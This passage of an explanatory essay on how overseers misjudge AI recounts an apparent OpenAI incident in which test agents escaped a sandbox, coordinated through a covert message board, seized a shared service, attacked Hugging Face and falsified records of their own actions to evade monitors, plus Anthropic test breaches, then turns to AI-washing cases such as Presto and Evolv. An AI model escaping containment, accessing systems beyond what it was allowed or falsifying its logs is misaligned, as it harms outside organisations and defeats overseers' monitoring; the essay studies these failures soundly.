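OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It restored limited access some weeks before publishing the post on 20 July, and had seen no serious breach since.

The feedback worked in this case, but OpenAI applied the lesson only to one model in one setting. A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and explained that it had deliberately left these safeguards off in the hacking test to measure what the models could do at full strength. The 20 July post had argued that models need close monitoring during use because no fixed set of tests can foresee every behaviour, but OpenAI had not treated the tests themselves as a use that needed monitoring.

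### The employees' warnings

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The *New York Times*, which saw messages from this exchange, reported it at the end of September. The story also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). DT Next's version adds the employees' claim that OpenAI introduced no extra security measures in response.

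In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the *Times* that OpenAI takes every concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them and recognises "a need to move faster". His quoted remarks do not address the emails. The story does not date the emails or name the executives who answered them, and its main witnesses are anonymous. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

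OpenAI has since confirmed the gap the employees complained about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was using monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI made it after improving the monitors with what it learned from the incident.

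### Alarms that did not travel upwards

Lower-level staff had warnings that seem not to have reached the people in charge. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service, then resumed the tests on 7 July.

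According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had seen the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in late May. The leaders therefore dealt with a software flaw and restarted the agents that had exploited it. Rebuilding the service happened to delete the messages, and on 8 July the agents started a new board.

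Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, run by a model that Hugging Face could not identify. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. By this account OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first, whereas California's complaint says that Hugging Face told OpenAI. Either way, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise its part.

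Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI came close to agreeing on 26 August, when it wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and, in a summary published the same day, that they "should have".

### What the outside investigators found

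Three people sent by METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, many despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone.

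This suggests that OpenAI had not considered that agents might pool their discoveries, and its controls made no allowance for it. The company had not underrated the skill of a single agent, since it already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High in cybersecurity. The technical report now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by how much one attacker can keep track of.

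The investigators also found a weakness in the third assumption, that monitoring would reveal misbehaviour. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained a successful, small-scale falsification. A monitor that read only those records could miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that the agents were open about such attempts in their reasoning. One of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had wanted companies to keep that reasoning readable.

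OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July and excluded its own inquiry and remedies from it. It could also redact anything non-public, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account and on the employees who spoke to the *Times* for what managers knew in May and June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries into serious incidents. These inquiries would focus on why the models misbehaved, so they might still leave out the managers' decisions.

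### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. It then began to put two independent layers of isolation around risky work, so that one unknown flaw would not be enough for an escape. It also required monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

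The new rule for alarms may matter most. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company is also defining who may halt a run and who may approve its restart.

The executives' corrected beliefs were more accurate but still too confident. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of past activity found other undetected unauthorised access. Executives reacted more strongly than they had to the warnings in the spring, pausing training of the most advanced models and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

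### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments.

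Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its AI models had hacked three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). For up to three months, Anthropic's executives could have believed in good faith that their tests had harmed nobody, although the evidence was in their own files. The company could have done the review in the spring. Its post cites OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and if the review began only then, it took at most nine days.

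OpenAI reviewed its own history and found similar events. In May its agents had used Hugging Face logins that other people had accidentally exposed online, in work unrelated to the July attack. The public learned of this on 26 August. Anthropic describes incidents that it discovered by searching, and it had needed somebody to read the records. At OpenAI, however, a team had seen unauthorised internet access at about the time it happened, and the company lacked a way to get that information to the people who could stop the tests.

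### A wrong belief or the release schedule

OpenAI argues that it could properly measure its models' hacking skill only without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse. In its preliminary experiments, the set-up used in ChatGPT cut the agents' tendency to break into systems by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Specialists had not foreseen the attack either, and one of the outside investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

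This defence justifies the lack of refusals better than the lack of monitors. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have lowered the models' scores, and OpenAI now requires one. The company also attributes the attack to a rare combination of events, including unsolvable tasks. But before the incident its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. More than a fifth of the test was therefore likely to lead a persistent agent to cheat.

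The release schedule best explains why the monitoring stayed incomplete. The executives reportedly answered the two employees by citing a deadline and did not claim that the monitoring was good enough. They could have acted without new information, since OpenAI already had the monitors and was using them elsewhere.

It explains the restart on 7 July less well. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no launch depended on it directly. The leaders who restarted the tests also did not know that the agents were cooperating, which was the most important fact. The pauses after 20 July are weak evidence that they would have acted on this knowledge, because by then OpenAI faced press coverage and, in August, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. The earlier pause of the long-running model is stronger evidence, since OpenAI stopped using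 it before the public knew of any problem. If the leaders had known on 6 July what the team saw in late May, they would probably have kept the tests off for longer.

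## Companies that exaggerated what their AI could do

OpenAI's executives underestimated what their agents could do together, but buyers of more ordinary AI products have often paid for abilities the products did not have.

"AI washing" means making false or inflated claims about the use or abilities of AI in a product or company. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* traces the term to "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how much a company does for the environment. Gary Gensler used the term "AI washing" in December 2023, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

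### How the United States prosecutes false claims

The SEC acts when a false claim misleads investors or an adviser's clients. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids companies from obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can break this rule through negligence alone. The Marketing Rule also forbids investment advisers from making untrue statements of material fact in advertisements.

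The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims that matter to a buyer's decision. As Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, the agency does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. Criminal prosecutors do have to prove intent, so a founder who sincerely overrates a product can break civil law without committing a crime.

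### Four cases about investors and clients

The SEC (2024) settled its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed since 2019 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI it described. The other firm, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. According to The Logic, Delphia's chief executive told clients that the SEC's press release was "more of a marketing stunt", but added that he was not disputing the facts.

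The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) describes the case of Presto Automation, which sold tablets to restaurants and went public in September 2022 as a maker of AI that takes drive-through orders. Presto told investors that its product, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began to install units with its own software, which only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in the Philippines and India read the text and typed in every order. A more advanced version, tested from June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

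Presto also reported that it completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention", by which it meant intervention by restaurant staff. Most investors thought it meant intervention by any person. If restaurant staff stepped in on five of 100 orders and workers abroad typed in all 100, Presto's rate would be 95%, but the rate those investors had in mind would be zero.

Senior executives knew this, and Presto still misled its investors. In January 2023 one of the executives objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto knew much less about the other version of the product, which used Hi Auto's units. It did not understand in detail how much human help those units needed, and it passed on Hi Auto's performance figures without checking them.

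Presto corrected its claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers helped enter orders. In November it said they helped with more than 70% of orders, and in December it admitted that this figure applied only to the few restaurants with the newest version of its software. At the other restaurants using Presto's own software, people handled all the orders. An analyst who covered the stock did not know how much of the work people did until the November filing, two years after Presto's first misleading statements.

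In the fourth case, federal prosecutors filed criminal fraud charges in April 2025 against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. The company had told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any online shop without human help. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero, that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate. If that is right, most of Nate's own employees misunderstood how the product worked.

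| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or allege | Who relied on it | Money raised | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI learns from clients' data to pick investments | No such AI | Clients | SEC gives no figure | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | First regulated AI financial adviser | False | Clients | SEC gives no figure | $175,000 |
| Presto | AI replaces human order takers | People entered most or all orders | Investors | About $65 million | Order to stop, no fine |
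| Nate | AI makes purchases without human help | Almost no automation | Investors | Over $40 million | Criminal charges and a civil suit by the SEC |

The SEC took Presto's finances into account when it settled, and Nasdaq had already suspended trading in the shares. A large fine would have reduced what the company's creditors and shareholders could still hope to recover. But letting a company raise $65 million on false statements and pay no fine does little to deter others. Charging a founder probably deters more, because a founder cannot pass the penalty on to investors.

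### What Evolv told its customers

Evolv Technologies, in Massachusetts, sells a walk-through weapons scanner called Express. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry, and software to determine which ones resemble weapons. Visitors do not have to stop or empty their pockets. Evolv advertised that Express could screen up to 3,600 people an hour, according to Fortune's *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI-based weapons detectors on subways* (2024).

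The FTC alleged that Evolv also promised its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, outperform metal detectors on speed and accuracy, and cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners by late 2024, and school systems made up about half of Evolv's business. Ohio's biggest school district signed a $3 million contract, and Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

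Customers can adjust the scanner's sensitivity, and a higher setting catches more weapons but raises more false alarms. Evolv advertised the benefits of both high and low settings at once. In October 2022 a student at a New York school stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that would mean stopping about 500 every morning, which would use up any savings on staff.

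In 2023 Evolv offered schools an even more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It warned them that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also suggested using conveyor belts to carry laptops and similar items around the scanner, which made the system much like an ordinary metal detector.

### Why school boards could not check

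The best evidence about Evolv's Express scanner came from a 2021 field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. In 2022, Evolv published a 25-page report of the test, in which the scanner did relatively well. A 52-page report showed that it had detected most guns but had missed two very small handguns on two passes, and had caught only 58% of knives. That report became public because the university released it by mistake to IPVM, a firm that researches security equipment.

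Evolv called the testers "fully independent". But the FTC's complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), alleges that Evolv helped to design the test, worked with the testers to remove negative findings, and sponsored luncheons at their conferences. Even a careful school board that asked for an outside evaluation would have received the edited one.

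Using the scanners would not have corrected the board's belief either. Staff discover a false alarm as soon as they open a bag and find a laptop, but nobody learns that the scanners missed a knife unless someone later finds or uses it. Rockford's scanners found five knives and kept raising alarms over laptops. *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* (Keller, 2025) reports more than 85,000 such false alarms between August 2023 and April 2024, apparently for the same district. After months of use, a board would know how disruptive the false alarms were but not how many knives the scanners had missed.

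Some buyers checked Evolv's scanner by sending people through it with known weapons. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, quotes the safety director of a school district in Madera, who had law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the result. He also says Evolv was open with him about the limits of the lower settings. Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to run their own tests. But a school board could have checked the claim this way only if it had the means to run a test and a reason to doubt the report it already had.

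Cera and Koppelman found many other satisfied customers. Alexandria, Virginia, recorded 71% fewer weapons-related incidents in its secondary schools during a trial. The numbers may be right even if the scanner misses many knives, because pupils who believe in it may leave their knives at home. But they compare schools before and after, without a comparison group of similar schools that had no scanners, so incidents may have fallen for other reasons. The publisher's investment fund also owned Evolv shares when the article appeared, so it stood to gain if readers' confidence returned.

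### The subway trial

On 15 March 2024, according to Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech The Gun Detection Tech Firm Said Wouldn’t Work*, Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, told investors that subways were not a good use for the company's scanners because of interference from the railway. Thirteen days later Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, announced a plan to try them in the city's subway. He called it a "Sputnik moment" (ArcaMax) and expected every turnstile to detect guns eventually (CBS News). He also claimed that "several thousand tests" had shown the system to work, but Vital City's *Subway Gun Scanners* reports that City Hall gave no further information about the tests.

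Police ran the scanners at 20 stations for 30 days from late July. In late August, after the trial ended, Adams called it "very impressive". The results came out only in October, in a four-sentence statement, after repeated requests from reporters and an article about the delay, according to City & State's *These supersmart metal detectors recovered 12 knives in one month!* (2024). The table compares the results with figures for schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, which Cera and Koppelman took from public records.

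| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | Seven months |
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alarms | 130 | 33,515 |
| Weapons found | 12 knives, no guns | 123, including guns and knives |
| Share of scans that raised an alarm | 4.7% | 23% |
| Share of alarms that found a weapon | 9% | 0.4% |

The total of 130 subway alarms assumes one alarm for each of the 12 knives and 118 false positives. The police put the false positive rate at 4.29%, which is false positives as a share of all scans. An opinion piece published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, put it at 90%, which is roughly their share of alarms. Both calculations are sound. The police figure is useful to a rider who wants to know the chance of a pointless search, while an officer deciding how to react to an alarm needs the Roosevelt House figure. Even the 12 knives may overstate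 the scanners' success, because police declined to say whether they were illegal weapons or pocket knives that riders may carry, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

The trial was far too small to show whether Express detects guns on the subway, so finding none proves less than the headlines suggested. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, the chance that none of 2,749 riders has one is 0.9999^2749, or about 76%, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found nothing. The trial averaged 91 scans a day, and at the advertised rate of 3,600 people an hour, one machine could have done all the scans in 46 minutes. Anyone with a gun could also have avoided the scanners by using another entrance.

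Adams was overconfident, treating the question as settled before the trial had begun. A better belief would probably not have changed much, because Evolv's own doubts about subways were public before his announcement, he had promoted the company since 2022, and two widely reported shootings had put him under pressure to act. In his favour, the city tried the scanners before buying any for the subway, and by October it had signed no contract for them.

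### The FTC's action against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint against Evolv on 26 November 2024 together with a settlement, which a court approved on 5 December. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or AI without reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as tests that qualified people have conducted objectively by accepted methods. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It later stressed that the FTC had not challenged the scanners' "core efficacy", only the company's descriptions of them.

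The settlement gave schools no refunds. Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency cannot use this kind of lawsuit to recover money for past deception. The commissioners could only make Evolv let some schools cancel their contracts, and Ferguson thought even this was at "the very edge" of their authority.

Schools that had signed contracts for Evolv's Express scanners between April 2022 and June 2023 had 60 days to cancel. Schools could not cancel if they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or bought more after using the first ones. But even a month of ordinary use would have shown a school only the false alarms, not the knives that the scanners missed. Evolv estimated that the eligible customers brought in about 4% of its recurring revenue, and several large districts said they would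 keep their scanners.

### The assumption that the system works

Raji and colleagues argue that people who worry about AI often share its sellers' belief that it works, which the researchers call the functionality assumption. Policymakers who make this assumption debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to abuse, and may never ask whether it does its job. For example, auditors of hiring software often check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. If the software can't do this, a fairer version still rejects people for no good reason.

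To show how AI products fail, Raji and colleagues sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 into four groups.

| Type of failure | How it happens | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No data could support the prediction, or nobody can collect it | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
| Engineering failure | Poor design, faulty construction or missing safeguards | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, built after its makers discarded two-thirds of the records as faulty |
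| Failure after deployment | Conditions change, an attacker interferes, or people use the system in ways its makers did not plan for | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photographs through facial recognition |
| Communication failure | The seller lies about or exaggerates what the system can do | ScaleFactor, whose "AI" accounting relied on dozens of human accountants |

The incidents came from a database that journalists contribute to, so they show how AI fails but not how often. A single product can also belong to several groups. Evolv's advertising was a communication failure if the FTC is right, while its product missed knives because of either an engineering failure or an unavoidable limit of the method.

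The paper's most damaging example for an overseer comes from Britain. In 2014 journalists found that some foreign students had paid others to take their English tests. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cheats, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, lacked the expertise to check these results, consulted no outside expert at first, and began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed on whether the method's error rate was 1% or 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 students were wrongly accused. Because the system flagged 97% of the tests it checked, the Home Office should have sought a second opinion before cancelling any visas.

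The debate over scanners in New York only partly fits Raji and colleagues' account. Civil liberties groups objected that searching riders was unconstitutional, but they also doubted from the start that the plan could work.

### Klarna's customer service

Executives may also overrate AI that works. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to raise profits by $40 million that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant,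 and later that year said it was doing the work of more than 850 staff.

Nobody has shown that the original figures were false, so this is not AI washing in the legal sense. The executives overlooked how well the assistant handled different kinds of problem. Counting chats can mislead because an assistant is likely to take over the easy ones. If 67 chats in every 100 are easy and take a person five minutes each, and the other 33 take 20 minutes each, an assistant that handles all the easy ones removes two-thirds of the chats but only a third of the work. The remaining staff then get only the difficult ones.

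Klarna was also preparing to go public, which it did in September 2025, so it had a reason to look like a leader in AI. That may explain why it announced the results after only one month. The quality problem took more than a year to come out, and Siemiatkowski admitted it several months before the share sale, when saying nothing might have been more convenient.

### What surveys say about boards

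BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in revenue. About 60% of the chief executives thought their board was rushing into AI, and more than a third thought it overestimated how far AI could replace human abilities. Many directors, by contrast, wanted their chief executives to be bolder.

BCG's survey recorded opinions and did not test what anyone knew. Chief executives may call a board misinformed when it asks for results they cannot deliver. On average, they believed that 35% of their performance review depended on returns from AI, while directors put the figure at 27%.

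Two of BCG's conclusions need care. BCG contrasts the chief executives' doubts with the 75% of directors who rated their own knowledge of AI as level with or ahead of their peers', but a director can be level with peers who know very little. BCG also suggests that directors who are unsure of their knowledge push for more speed because they fear missing out. Only 2% of directors, about five people, called themselves uncertain, and the chart for this group shows a split of 40%, 20% and 40%, which fits a group of five. If BCG based its suggestion on that chart, a couple of directors could have produced the pattern.

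The most widely quoted figure is that 66% of boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* attributes it to a McKinsey survey of directors, along with the finding that AI is not on the agenda of nearly one board in three. *Governance of AI*, by the Deloitte leaders Marks, Abrash and Probst, uses the same quoted words and reports 66% and 31% from Deloitte's own survey, down from 79% and 45% in the previous round. Two surveys are very unlikely to agree so closely, so McKinsey probably repeated Deloitte's result and Axios took it for McKinsey's own.

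The wrong attribution could make one survey look like two that confirm each other. It also misidentified the respondents. Deloitte surveyed executives as well as directors, so part of the 66% is managers' opinion of their boards. The error also hid Deloitte's main finding, that boards had improved.

BCG and Deloitte both sell AI advice to the companies they survey, and a finding that boards know too little or move too slowly helps them sell it. Marks and colleagues follow each result with questions for boards from Deloitte's governance guide. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but neither survey can show whether a board correctly understands any AI system. A better survey would ask directors factual questions, such as what the error rate of their company's most important AI product is, and check the answers against the company's records.

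### Overrating a product while underrating the frontier

A person can overrate an AI product on the market and underrate the best AI in existence at the same time, because they are different systems. Express was on sale in the same years as the models that led to Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody can judge how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws from how well Express detects knives. The table gives invented examples of decisions an overseer could make because of each error.

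| Overseer | Overrates a product | Underrates the best models |
|---|---|---|
| School board | Buys scanners and dismisses guards | Leaves old network software unrepaired, although AI can now attack it |
| Company board | Cuts customer-service staff before measuring quality | Lets agents run without monitoring |
| Legislature | Debates how to make a useless hiring tool fair | Passes no rule on testing models that can hack |

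Overseers who overrate an AI product spend money on it and remove safeguards that worked, while those who underrate the most advanced AI usually do nothing. Overrating often comes to light sooner, because a company runs out of money or customers complain, whereas a missing precaution does no harm until somebody needs it.

An official who has bought a scanner that misses knives may decide to discount every claim about AI, but this can lead her to underestimate some systems while still overestimating others. If she halved every claim, she would still have believed that Presto's own software handled about 47% of orders unaided, when at most restaurants it handled none. She would also have underestimated Mythos Preview, even though independent tests largely confirmed its skill at exploiting flaws.

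Raji and colleagues were right in 2022 that many deployed AI systems did not work at all, but they made a poor forecast partly on that basis. They called fears of humans losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". Four years later OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI stopped them, so this was not the lasting loss of control that people feared, but it was much closer than the paper led readers to expect. The paper's evidence came from products such as benefit formulas and facial recognition, which could not show how fast the best models would improve.
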